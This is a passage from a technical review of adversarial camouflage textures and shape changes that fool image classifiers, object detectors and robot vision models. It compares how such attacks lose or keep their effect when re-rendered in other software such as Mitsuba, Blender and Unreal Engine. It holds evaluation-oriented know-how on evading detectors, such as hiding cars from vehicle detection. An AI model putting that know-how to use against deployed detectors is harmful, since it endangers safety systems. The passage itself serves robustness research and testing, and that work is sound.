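The detector in the four-value example withstood the texture made for R, but it was not robust in R′, where another texture within the same limits defeated it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the general relationship. They consider an attack that the attacker computes on a surrogate classifier and uses against a target classifier. If the attacker can change the input by a total length of at most ε and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, then

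increase in the target's loss = ε × cos(angle) × |target's gradient|

where the angle is the one between the surrogate's gradient and the target's gradient. An attack computed on the target itself has an angle of zero and a cosine of 1, so the borrowed attack can never do better.

The formula also applies to a change of renderer, because the same detector is a different function of the texture when it receives pictures from R′ instead of R. In the example, the two lists of sensitivities have a cosine of 0.62. Under a limit on the L2 norm of the texture change, the texture made for R would therefore have 62% of the effect in R′ that a texture made for R′ could have. Under the example's limit on each separate value, it would have 50%.

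A texture that fails after the move therefore gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable the detector is. Phute and colleagues, who used their UnDREAM system to show that a patch made outside Unreal failed inside it, also optimized textures using images rendered in Unreal. These textures cut the mAP of the detector DETR from 100% to 6.9%. The patch and the textures were different attacks, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the renderer, but the textures' success does show that a realistic engine doesn't by itself protect a detector. Random noise, which is designed without a renderer, also hid a car in Unreal at dusk.

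Suppose a safety team renders published camouflage textures in CARLA and finds that its detector still detects the car. The team has therefore learned little about an attacker who optimizes on CARLA's images. The textures may also be weak for reasons unrelated to their design. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on vehicle camouflage, hold that how well a renderer reproduces real scenes largely limits how strong an attack can be, so they moved older attacks to a common renderer before comparing their own method with them.

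Attacks are also harder to compare when each paper uses its own renderer. Phute and colleagues note in *ALLUDE* that vehicle camouflage methods come with their own renderers and texture formats, which tie their evaluation to those renderers. Each score measured that way is inflated by an unknown amount, and the attack with the highest published score may just be the one whose score is most inflated.

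### When the test renderer is easier to fool

The bound from Demontis and colleagues compares two attacks in the same renderer, so it does not determine whether one attack will do better or worse in a second renderer. Suppose all the sensitivities in R′ were three times larger: (1.2, −0.3, −0.6, 0.3). The texture made for R would then lower the score in R′ by 1.2, more than the 1.0 it achieved in R, although a texture made for R′ would lower it by 2.4. The starting score matters too. If the plain car scored only 0.3 in R′ because the scene was darker, the original drop of 0.4 would be enough to hide it.

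Huang and colleagues optimized a set of attacks against the classifier DenseNet-121 and also tested them on another classifier, EfficientNet-B0. When the test moved from nvdiffrast to the mesh program MeshLab, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 74.7% on DenseNet-121 but rose from 40.6% to 43.0% on EfficientNet-B0. The selection argument gives less reason to expect inflation on EfficientNet-B0, because the optimizer never used its scores.

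Changing the renderer can also reverse an attack's effect. In experiments by Meloni and colleagues, adversarial textures cut Inception-v3's accuracy on one of the ten objects by at least 95% in PyTorch3D, but the same textures raised its accuracy on that object by 8% to 15% in Unity.

Success rates also measure the bias only crudely, because they record only whether the score crossed a threshold. If the plain car in the four-value example scored 0.3 in both renderers, the texture made for R would lower its score to −0.7 in R and −0.1 in R′. Both scores are below the threshold, so retained success would be 1.0, even though the texture had lost 60% of its effect. An attack that succeeds on every image in R also can't have a higher success rate in R′, so its retained success is at most 1 regardless of the renderers. Reporting the average detector score alongside the success rate would show the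 lost effect.

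## Attacks re-rendered in ray tracers and other software

Researchers have re-rendered finished attacks in software other than game engines, including ray tracers, a mesh editor and the built-in renderers of robot simulators. Most of the scenes are simpler than a street in CARLA, often with a single object on a plain background. This should make it easier to change only the renderer, although few of the experiments kept everything else exactly the same.

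### Small shape changes in Mitsuba

*MeshAdv* (Xiao et al., posted in 2018 and presented at CVPR 2019) includes an early test of this kind. Xiao and colleagues optimized 3,024 adversarial shapes against each of two classifiers in Neural Mesh Renderer, and nearly 100% of the shapes were classified as their target label. They then rendered the shapes with the same camera, light and classifiers in the original Mitsuba, a 2010 ray tracer that returns no gradients. The objects had a uniform color, so texture layout and filtering can't explain any drop in attack success. The remaining differences between the renderers are mainly in shadows, light bouncing between surfaces, and edges.

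The table gives the untargeted success rates in Mitsuba. Each row groups the shapes by the attack's target label, so the "chair" row contains airplanes, boats and other objects that the attack tried to get classified as chairs.

| Intended label | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
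| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

These averages are untargeted success rates, while the nearly 100% from Neural Mesh Renderer is a targeted rate, so dividing one by the other would mix two metrics. Retained untargeted success can still be estimated. Every shape that received its intended label in Neural Mesh Renderer also counts as mislabeled there, so the untargeted rate was at least 99.8%, and retained untargeted success was about 0.60 for both classifiers.

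The attack may have caused fewer of the errors in Mitsuba than the transfer results suggest. The classifiers recognized every unaltered object in Neural Mesh Renderer, but the transfer results don't include a test on unaltered objects in Mitsuba. If DenseNet misread 20% of the unaltered objects there, and misread the same ones after the attack, the attack would have fooled it on only about half of the objects it could otherwise recognize.

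The targeted attack barely transferred, in clear contrast to the untargeted one. Xiao and colleagues show this in a chart, without an overall rate.

The optimization probably made these shapes fragile. It used one fixed camera and one fixed light per shape, and it tuned the penalty on uneven vertex movement to keep the changes slight. In 99.3% of 3,820 judgments, people who saw an altered object for two seconds still recognized it. The vertices moved most where the surface curves sharply and lies close to the camera, because a small movement there tilts the surface a lot and so changes its shading. Neural Mesh Renderer and Mitsuba differ most in shading.

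### Fitting an unknown camera and light

Xiao and colleagues also considered an attacker who doesn't know the camera and light in the Mitsuba scene. The attacker has the mesh, a Mitsuba image of the unaltered object in its place, and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Adjust the camera in Neural Mesh Renderer until the object's outline matches the mask.
2. Keep that camera, and adjust five directional lights and an ambient light until the object's pixels look as much as possible like those in the Mitsuba image.
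3. Optimize the shape in Neural Mesh Renderer with these estimates, adding small random changes to the camera and light, until the victim model makes the intended mistake with high confidence.
4. Put the altered shape into the original scene, render it in Mitsuba and run the victim model on the image.

Step 2 can only approximate the scene, because Neural Mesh Renderer applies the same lights everywhere.

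The procedure worked in two demonstrations. An altered airliner under an outdoor sky received the intended label "hammerhead" (a shark). In another scene, an altered version of a standard rabbit test mesh made YOLOv3 miss the leftmost chair in the room. Each demonstration involved one object in one scene from one camera, so they provide little evidence of how often the procedure works. Mitsuba also supplied the image used for fitting, so this was not a strict re-rendering test.

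The airliner is still a useful case because, in the earlier test, targeted shapes barely transferred even when the attacker knew the exact camera and light. Uncertainty about the scene therefore can't have been the main obstacle in that test. The new procedure added random variation and required high confidence, and either change could have helped. With only one example, the result could also be luck.

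### Agents and robots in simulators

A moving agent sees an attack from many positions, and its mistakes change what it sees next. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang et al., 2020) tested attacks on agents that walk through simulated houses to answer questions, such as which room contains the chessboard. It used Neural Renderer to alter the textures of objects the agent passed, such as a sofa and a laptop, changing each rendered pixel by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. When an agent called PACMAN started 30 steps from the target, it answered 44.2% of questions correctly in unaltered houses and 4.3% in altered ones.

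They then saved the altered houses as files and loaded them into the simulator's own renderer, which uses OpenGL, a standard interface for real-time graphics. Like Neural Renderer, OpenGL rasterizes triangles, so the two renderers are of the same general kind. The attack still worked but was less effective. The results appear only in charts, so the size of the drop can't be determined precisely.

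Liu and colleagues offer several explanations, one of which is that the OpenGL renderer needed the textures as JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. JPEG coarsely stores rapid variation within each block of 8 × 8 samples and often keeps color at half resolution. Natural surfaces lose little from this, but an adversarial texture may depend on the discarded detail. This would be an export loss, like the one from converting per-triangle colors to a UV image. Scoring the agent on the JPEG textures in Neural Renderer would measure it.

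They also suggest that small differences in rendering parameters disturbed the textures, and that the optimizer had overfitted or underfitted. The overfitting explanation repeats the selection argument. Underfitting seems less likely, since the textures had already cut PACMAN's accuracy by about 90% in Neural Renderer. They also point out that attacking a 3D scene is harder than attacking pixels directly, but this is equally true in both renderers and so can't explain a difference between them. They ran no experiment to separate these causes.

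More recent work on robots tries to remove the mismatch in advance. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulator MuJoCo renders the scene, nvdiffrast renders the object under attack, and a mask combines the two images. At every step, the setup copies the object's pose, the camera and the lighting values from MuJoCo to nvdiffrast.

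The two pipelines give nearly the same results with ordinary textures. The model OpenVLA failed 11.8% to 45.4% of tasks, depending on the task suite, when MuJoCo rendered everything, and the combined images raised these rates by at most 1.2 percentage points. This check covers only unattacked objects, so an adversarial texture could still exploit a difference that ordinary textures don't reveal.

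The most informative experiments switched off parts of the alignment:

| Setup used to optimize the texture | Tasks OpenVLA failed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 24.1% |
| Full alignment | 88.1% |
| Lighting not aligned | 76.8% |
| Camera and pose not aligned | 65.8% |

Since 24.1% of tasks fail without an attack, the full attack added 64.0 percentage points. It added 52.7 without aligned lighting and 41.7 without an aligned camera and pose, so the geometric mismatch removed about a third of the effect and the lighting mismatch about a sixth. Because these losses come from deliberately misaligning one pipeline, they are better evidence about single causes than most comparisons between two complete programs. They may not carry over to street scenes, because a tabletop whose lighting can be described with a few numbers is much easier to match than a car under a real sky.

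Other papers on robot attacks report only the score in the test renderer. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) optimized the texture of a mustard bottle so that a robot arm would reach for it instead of a can of soup. It used a differentiable renderer for optimization and the SAPIEN simulator's standard renderer for all evaluations. This avoids the inflated score, but retained success can't be calculated without a score from the differentiable renderer.

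### Chosen labels that survived

Huang and colleagues (posted 2023, CVPR 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Xiao and colleagues about targeted attacks. They optimized 100 objects in nvdiffrast, mainly through color, each toward a randomly chosen wrong label. They then rendered the objects in MeshLab and Blender, which they describe as commercial, though both are free and open source. They counted how often the classifier returned the chosen label over 100 random views of each object and reported no significant loss.

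Their figures do show a loss. The last column averages their results for the ten classifiers that played no part in the optimization.

| Surrogate | Renderer | Success on the surrogate | Average on ten other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-101 | MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | nvdiffrast | 96.7% | 51.1% |
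| DenseNet-121 | MeshLab | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Blender | 88.8% | 35.3% |

On the surrogate models, retained success was 0.94 and 0.92 in Blender but 0.68 and 0.77 in MeshLab. Blender is the more sophisticated program, so extra realism doesn't by itself weaken an attack. A simple program can also draw an object quite differently from the renderer used to optimize the attack.

A control test on the unaltered object matters less for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, because a classifier with 1,000 labels will seldom give that object the one wrong label the attacker picked at random. These targeted rates are therefore less likely than the untargeted rates from Mitsuba to include errors the classifier would have made anyway.

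For textures made on ResNet-101, the table shows that moving to Blender alone lowered the success rate by 5 points, and moving to other classifiers alone lowered it by 24. Both changes together lowered it to 47.9%, below the figure of about 62% expected if each change removed a fixed proportion of the successes. On the other classifiers, moving to Blender lowered the success rate by more than 17 points.

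The selection argument suggests the reverse, that changing the renderer should weaken the attack more on the surrogate, whose scores the optimizer used. A likely explanation is that the optimizer raised the chosen label's score so far above the others on the surrogate that a small loss of effect didn't change the answer. On another classifier, the chosen label may lead only narrowly. Measuring the renderer's effect on the surrogate alone could therefore underestimate its effect on an attack against an unfamiliar model.

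Several design choices could explain why these targeted attacks survived when the earlier shapes did not. Huang and colleagues averaged over random poses, distances and viewpoints, and over random contrast and blur, which resemble some of the differences between renderers. Their restricted search also favored smooth patterns. The finished object stores its colors at the vertices, so the pattern can't have finer detail than the mesh allows, which leaves less for texture filtering to remove.

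The changes were also easier to see. Images of the attacked objects differed from the originals by a typical error of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 for clean reconstructions. A stronger pattern can lose more of its effect when the renderer changes and still succeed. Consistent with this, increasing the penalty for visible changes tenfold lowered success.

It is unclear which of these mattered most. The version that set vertex colors directly would have been a natural comparison, but Huang and colleagues tested it only in nvdiffrast. If it had largely stopped working in Blender, the restricted search would be the best explanation. If it had kept working, the random transformations or the size of the changes would look more important.

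### Cars seen from above

In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tried to hide cars in aerial images using textures and shapes that they moved from PyTorch3D to Cycles, Blender's ray tracer. They optimized each attack against three detectors together (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5), then tested each detector separately and averaged the results.

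Their success measure includes a plain-car control. They rendered every scene twice, with the plain and the attacked car, and calculated

effective success = (cars found plain but missed attacked − cars missed plain but found attacked) ÷ cars found plain

| Attack | PyTorch3D | Blender | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture without limits | 95.8% | 70.0% | 0.73 |
| Texture made of large square blocks | 94.8% | 63.8% | 0.67 |
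| Texture that leaves windows and similar parts plain | 75.8% | 44.4% | 0.59 |
| Blocks in five fixed colors, windows plain | 12.7% | 44.6% | 3.5 |
| Random blocks in five fixed colors | 3.2% | 20.2% | 6.4 |
| Shape only | 89.8% | 78.9% | 0.88 |

When re-rendered in Blender, the strong textures lost between a quarter and two fifths of their success. The weak textures became more successful, and so did an unoptimized random pattern. The detectors were evidently easier to confuse in Blender, which isn't surprising because Yeghiazaryan and colleagues had trained them on PyTorch3D images. On unaltered cars, the detectors' average precision was above 99% in PyTorch3D and between 79% and 98% in Blender.

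The move to Blender thus had two opposing effects. It removed any advantage the textures gained from PyTorch3D's rendering, but it also gave the detectors unfamiliar images, on which almost any odd pattern worsened their performance. The 0.73 reflects both effects, so the loss from changing the renderer alone may be larger. The backgrounds also changed, from Google Maps images to aerial photographs from a New Zealand government agency.

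Coarse blocks did not protect the attack from the change of renderer, although blocks about 15 centimeters wide should survive texture filtering better than fine detail. Filtering may not have been the main problem. The PyTorch3D pipeline already rendered each image at four times the final size, averaged it down and blurred the cars, so the optimizer had little chance to exploit false patterns.

In the same experiment, the attack was instead more successful in Blender than in PyTorch3D when measured by average precision. The unlimited texture lowered the detectors' average precision by 51 points in PyTorch3D and by 63 in Blender. Dividing each drop by the average precision for the plain car gives success rates of about 0.51 and 0.72, so the retained success is 1.4 instead of 0.73.

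A probable reason is that 13,461 of the 14,459 Blender images contained no cars, while every PyTorch3D test image had at least one. False boxes on the images without cars lower average precision but do not affect effective success. Both measures are valid, but either one alone would mislead a reader about whether the attack weakened.

The supplement to *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* reports tests of the same attacks, in the same Blender images, on versions of the three detectors trained on real aerial photographs. The unlimited texture reached an effective success of 98.7% to 99.6% on these versions, compared with an average of 70.0% on the detectors it was made for. This increase from changing the victim model was about as large as the earlier drop from changing the renderer.

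Random textures also succeeded against these detectors, with an effective success between 35% and 84% depending on the pattern and the detector. Much of the success in Blender may therefore come from the detectors' unfamiliarity with patterned cars. Only the margin over a random pattern is evidence that the optimization still had an effect in Blender.

### Shape against texture, targeted against untargeted

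The table compares the results that have usable rates. It also includes the average for the textures that Meloni and colleagues moved from PyTorch3D to Unity, at the middle of the three limits they tried. For studies with two surrogates, it gives both ratios.

| Study | Attack | Goal | Test renderer | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Small shape changes | Any wrong label | Mitsuba | About 0.60 |
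| Xiao and colleagues | Small shape changes | Chosen label | Mitsuba | Near 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Visible color changes, slight shape changes | Chosen label | MeshLab | 0.68, 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | Visible color changes, slight shape changes | Chosen label | Blender | 0.94, 0.92 |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues | Texture | Hide the car | Blender | 0.73 |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues | Large shape changes | Hide the car | Blender | 0.88 |
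| Meloni and colleagues | Texture | Any wrong label | Unity | 0.64, 0.41 |

Shape attacks have some of the worst and some of the best results, and the size of the change seems to explain this better than the type of attack. Two correct renderers given the same mesh and camera will draw nearly the same outline, but they can shade the surface inside it very differently. The small shape changes worked largely through shading, and they fared badly. The shape attack on cars could push parts of the bodywork outward by up to 40% of the car's width, about 70 centimeters on an ordinary car, which alters the outline in any program. The attack is not subtle, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call it impractical.

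A fair comparison of texture and shape attacks would give both the same budget and then change the renderer. Liu and colleagues did the first part, applying the same limit on pixel changes to both in Neural Renderer. Altered textures cut the PACMAN agent's accuracy to 4.3%, while altered shapes cut it only to 27.1%. People had more trouble with the shapes, recognizing 32.7% of those objects compared with 83.3% of the objects with altered textures. These results don't show which kind of attack works better in other renderers. Xiao and colleagues also made both kinds, each with nearly 100% success in Neural Mesh Renderer, but tested only the shapes in Mitsuba.

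The evidence on attack goals is a little clearer. For one set of shapes, re-rendering in Mitsuba removed nearly all cases of the attacker's chosen label but left about 60% of the errors, which fits the expectation that targeted attacks lose more. Yet the targeted attacks of Huang and colleagues kept more of their success in Blender than the untargeted textures of Meloni and colleagues kept in Unity. Targeted attacks can still work in another renderer if the attacker prepares for variation and accepts visible changes. The failure in Mitsuba is best read as applying to slight changes made for one view and one light.

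## Vehicle camouflage re-rendered in game engines

Game engines can render streets, weather and glossy paint, and the attacks researchers most often test in them are camouflage textures for cars. Two of these attacks from 2021, DAS and FCA, serve as baselines in much of the later work. Their textures were optimized with Neural Renderer, and other groups have since rendered the published textures in Unreal.

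### The original scores of DAS and FCA

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents DAS, which targets a detector's attention map, the map of which parts of an image most influence the detector's output. The optimizer changes the car's texture until the map's bright region over the car breaks into small, faint patches. To keep the car from looking suspicious, the texture starts as an ordinary picture, such as a smiley-face sticker, and a penalty discourages changes to it. For the same change in color, the penalty is 81 times heavier along the picture's outlines, because people recognize things largely by shape. The pattern covers only the roof, hood and doors.

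FCA covers the whole body except the windows, tires and lights. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 3,000 CARLA test images from the DAS study, so the two attacks' scores can be compared. They also made a version of DAS that covers the full body. The table gives the rate of correct detections at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Plain car | DAS | DAS, full body | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
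| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 65.8% | 49.9% | 28.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 70.2% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

These scores come from composites, so Unreal never lit either texture. The four detectors do not include YOLOv3, FCA's surrogate, so the FCA texture had already worked on models it was not optimized against, but nobody had yet tested it in a renderer other than the one used to optimize it.

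FCA's multi-view tests used Neural Renderer images with a plain background, and the attack success rate on YOLOv5 ranged from 69% to 100% depending on the camera's distance and direction. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the texture transfers to a different kind of image, but only the background and the camera positions had changed.

Both teams also stuck printed patterns on toy cars and took 144 photographs of each. In the FCA photographs, correct detections by Faster R-CNN fell from 88.9% to 24.3%, and those by YOLOv5 fell from 100% to 65.3%. YOLOv5 still detected the car in every photograph with the DAS pattern.

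### The published files in Unreal Engine 4

*ACTIVE* contains the closest thing to a strict re-rendering test of these textures. It applied the files released by the DAS and FCA teams to the Audi e-tron in the CARLA town where both teams had worked. According to its supplement, Unreal Engine 4 rendered the cars with its high-quality "Epic" settings. YOLOv3 then scored these images and those from each attack's original pipeline.

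The plain car had an AP@0.5 of 0.996 in Unreal. Success in the table is 1 minus the ratio of the camouflaged car's AP to that figure.

| Texture | AP, original pipeline | AP, Unreal 4 | Success, original pipeline | Success, Unreal 4 | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.886 | 0.961 | 11% | 3% | 0.32 |
| FCA | 0.521 | 0.923 | 48% | 7% | 0.15 |
| DTA | 0.169 | 0.420 | 83% | 58% | 0.70 |
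| ACTIVE | 0.013 | 0.073 | 99% | 93% | 0.94 |

FCA lost about 85% of its success, whereas strong textures that other researchers moved to Blender or Unity had kept 41% to 73% of theirs. A change of victim model can't explain FCA's loss, because YOLOv3 was used both to score the two sets of images and to compute FCA's gradients.

DTA and ACTIVE kept far more of their effectiveness when re-rendered. Both computed gradients through neural networks trained on images rendered in Unreal Engine, so the optimizer had already worked with an approximation of the engine's lighting.

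The ratios are somewhat uncertain because the only plain-car score comes from Unreal, and a plain car drawn by Neural Renderer might have scored lower. If it had scored 0.90, FCA's success in the original pipeline would have been 42% and its retained success 0.17, so the conclusion would still hold. *ACTIVE* also doesn't specify whether the two sets of images matched view for view. Some of the drop may also come from converting FCA's per-triangle colors to a UV image, although that conversion seemed to have little effect in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

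*ACTIVE* attributes the result to light reflecting off the car's metallic surface, which hides most of the DAS and FCA patterns. Neural Renderer does not render these reflections, so the optimization did not favor colors that would stay visible under them.

### Car paint and stickers

Zhou and colleagues ran two sets of RAUCA tests that bear on this explanation. In the original study, they gave the e-tron a paint-like surface in their main CARLA dataset. For the extended version, they switched to a sticker-like material to match the printed stickers on their toy cars, and apparently used it in the test images too. Both times, they used the official texture files for DAS, FCA and ACTIVE.

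The next table gives each texture's success, averaged over the same six detectors, in sixteen kinds of weather not used to optimize the RAUCA texture.

| Texture | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 15% | 19% |
| DAS | 8% | 8% |
| FCA | 23% | 39% |
| ACTIVE | 38% | 68% |
| RAUCA, original version | 52% | 77% |

Noise and DAS hardly changed, while the three optimized textures that cover the whole car gained 16 to 30 points. If the later images had simply been harder for the detectors, noise should have gained about as much as the others. A less reflective surface would produce this pattern, because it lets more of the designed colors reach the camera. But the weather and camera positions probably changed as well, and no test varied the material alone.

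Photographs give the simulated results some support. In the original study, Zhou and colleagues photographed a toy e-tron covered in printed FCA stickers at noon, in the afternoon, at night and in artificial fog. YOLOv3's AP was 0.493, compared with 0.770 for the plain toy. The attack's success rate was therefore 36%, versus 21% for the same texture and detector in the main CARLA test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attack was easier from their real camera positions. Paper also reflects less than car paint, which would make the attack easier too. In the photographs for the extended version, FCA's success rate on YOLOv3 was 28%.

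The choice of material therefore matters when someone uses an engine to predict a real attack. A painted or lacquered car would behave more like the glossy model, and a car wrapped in matte film more like the sticker. A researcher who leaves CARLA's default paint on the car may underestimate an attack that uses matte film.

### What random noise can do

Almost any strange pattern makes a car harder to recognize, so comparing an attack only with a plain car doesn't show how much of its success comes from optimization. Testing random noise on the same car gives a rough measure of how much a strange pattern reduces recognition without optimization.

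*ACTIVE* includes this control in a broader Unreal test, with the e-tron at 50 random locations and cameras 5 to 15 meters away on all sides. Three of the detectors have the same names as detectors in the FCA study, so the scores can stand next to the original ones:

| Detector | FCA in composites | FCA in Unreal 4 | Noise in Unreal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN | 60% | 16% | 15% |
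| Mask R-CNN | 65% | 15% | 27% |

The composite column comes from a different study, with other camera positions, other copies of the detectors and a slightly different metric, so dividing one column by another would not give a true retained success. The two Unreal columns come from the same test, in which FCA was about as effective as noise on two detectors and less effective on the third, YOLOv3, which FCA was built to fool. The car's AP on YOLOv3 was 0.70 with noise and 0.77 with FCA.

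Zhou and colleagues found much the same in CARLA. Averaged over six detectors, AP was 0.785 for the plain car, 0.666 with noise, and 0.639 with FCA, which they call "only slightly better than random camouflage". RAUCA lowered AP much further, to 0.407.

DAS did worse than noise in both studies, with an average AP of 0.725 in the RAUCA tests. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to its partial coverage, and the results for a full-body version of DAS in the FCA study support this explanation. The noise covered the entire body, so the comparison reflects the painted area as much as the quality of the pattern. UPC, an older attack that uses patches on parts of the car, also did worse than noise on all six detectors in another *ACTIVE* test.

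Noise may be too weak a baseline. *ACTIVE* also tested an ordinary, unoptimized camouflage pattern, which beat noise on all four detectors in the broader test. Its average AP was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for noise and 0.64 for CAMOU, an early attack that trained a neural network to imitate both the engine and the detector and then took gradients from that network. *ACTIVE* had even re-optimized CAMOU for YOLOv3 and this car. Some of the apparent effect of adversarial optimization in an engine may come from having large, contrasting blotches on a car.

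How much noise lowers AP also depends on the detector. In an *ACTIVE* test on five cars that the attack had not trained on, noise cut YOLOv7's AP by 7%, from 0.925 to 0.857, and cut the AP of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, by 43%, from 0.838 to 0.478. An attack that halves AP has therefore gained much more from optimization if the detector is YOLOv7 than if it is Deformable DETR, whose AP noise alone nearly halves.

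### Scores from the engine alone

Some studies report attack scores only from the engine, without matching scores from the renderer used for optimization, so retained success can't be calculated. *PADetBench*, which gives a fixed ranking of attacks inside CARLA, is the largest example. Phute and colleagues also criticize it for sampling still viewpoints, which can't show how an attack holds up as a camera moves around the car.

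In shooting games, some cheating programs watch the screen with an object detector and aim at whatever it identifies as a player. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial textures as a defense against these programs. One kind of texture goes on the player models and lowers the detector's confidence. Another goes on fixed scenery and looks like a player to the detector but not to people, so aiming at it exposes the cheating program.

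An optimizer generated the textures with a differentiable renderer, averaging over many rendering conditions. In tests with a real game and an existing cheating program, the camouflage succeeded 85.1% of the time and the decoys 96.9%.

These numbers show that a texture from a differentiable renderer can work very well in a game engine. But a game is an easier setting than a street in CARLA, because the game's developer has the exact meshes, UV maps, materials and lights, and can choose where to put the decoys. Someone using a camouflage file made for another group's renderer has none of these advantages.

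### Published textures in thirteen Unreal 5.7 scenes

*ALLUDE* is the most detailed test of published camouflage in a current engine. Phute and colleagues repaired the UV map, applied the CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA textures to CARLA's e-tron, and rendered them in Unreal Engine 5.7. They added a plain car and a car with random noise, and scored all five versions on DETR.

Nine scenes vary the weather with the camera fixed. The other four are all set at clear noon and vary the view: a still camera in front of the car, a flyover, a tight orbit at 5 to 10 meters and a wide orbit at 20 to 30 meters. All scores are mAP@50, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

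| Scene | Plain | Noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
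| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noon, still camera in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Noon, flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Noon, tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Noon, wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

For the weather scenes, *ALLUDE* puts the camera in front of the car in the main text but at a raised position in the table's caption. The caption fits the scores better. FCA scores 1.00 at clear noon in the weather series but 0.53 at clear noon with the camera in front, so these can't be the same view.

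Phute and colleagues describe RAUCA as suppressing detection in every kind of weather, and its score was zero in all nine scenes. But noise alone brought the score to 0.10 or below at dusk, at night, in medium and heavy rain and in heavy fog, while DETR always found the plain car. RAUCA's zeros in those five scenes are therefore weak evidence that its optimization matters. The useful evidence comes from clear noon, light rain, and light and medium fog, where noise left the score between 0.53 and 1.00.

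The older textures did worse in the same comparison. FCA clearly beat noise in only two of the nine weather scenes, light and medium fog, and was much worse than noise in light rain (0.98 versus 0.53). CAMOU never beat noise by more than 0.10. In heavy fog, DETR detected the CAMOU car every time but never detected the car with the noise texture.

Of the 36 weather scores for textured cars, 27 are exactly 0.00 or 1.00. The camera and the car stand still for 48 frames, so the frames are nearly alike, and a detector whose confidence is just above or below its threshold will tend to give the same result in each one. A small change in fog or light can then flip the whole score, which may be why the score for noise drops from 1.00 in medium fog to 0.00 in heavy fog. Each score effectively describes one picture, so the series should not be read as a smooth effect of weather.

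The orbits and the flyover are more informative because each averages over about 100 different pictures. The next table gives each texture's average over all four views, converted to success relative to the plain car.

| Texture | Average mAP@50 over four views | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.96 | 0% |
| CAMOU | 0.86 | 10% |
| Noise | 0.81 | 15% |
| FCA | 0.74 | 22% |
| RAUCA | 0.46 | 52% |

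CAMOU did worse than noise. FCA did a little better than noise on average, but only because of the front view and the wide orbit. In the flyover and the tight orbit, DETR detected the FCA car more often than the noise car. RAUCA beat noise in all four views, although by just 0.09 in the flyover and 0.11 in the tight orbit.

Phute and colleagues conclude that tests from still cameras can make an attack look stronger than it is. Two RAUCA results fit this conclusion. The attack fell from complete success in the weather scenes to 52% over the four views, and in the front view even a second still camera raised its score from 0.00 to 0.20.

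*ALLUDE* also describes its ranking, with RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest, as consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results. Earlier tests support only part of that ranking. Zhou and colleagues' main comparisons put RAUCA ahead of FCA but don't include CAMOU. In *ACTIVE*, which does include it, CAMOU beat FCA on all four detectors. One likely reason for the reversal is that *ACTIVE* re-optimized CAMOU for its own scenes and detector, while *ALLUDE* used a texture from an attack on Mask R-CNN.

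### A new detector as well as a new engine

None of the published textures tested in *ALLUDE* targeted DETR. FCA and RAUCA took their gradients from YOLOv3, and CAMOU from a network that imitated Mask R-CNN. All their scores, including FCA's failure at clear noon, therefore reflect both the change of victim model and the change of renderer.

Other results make the renderer a plausible cause. *ACTIVE* used YOLOv3 throughout, and FCA still lost 85% of its success when transferred to Unreal 4. That test used an older engine and a different view, so it can't establish what happened in Unreal 5.7. The detector may also have contributed. On Deformable DETR in CARLA, Zhou and colleagues measured an AP of 0.555 for FCA and 0.581 for noise, so optimizing on YOLOv3 gave almost no benefit over noise.

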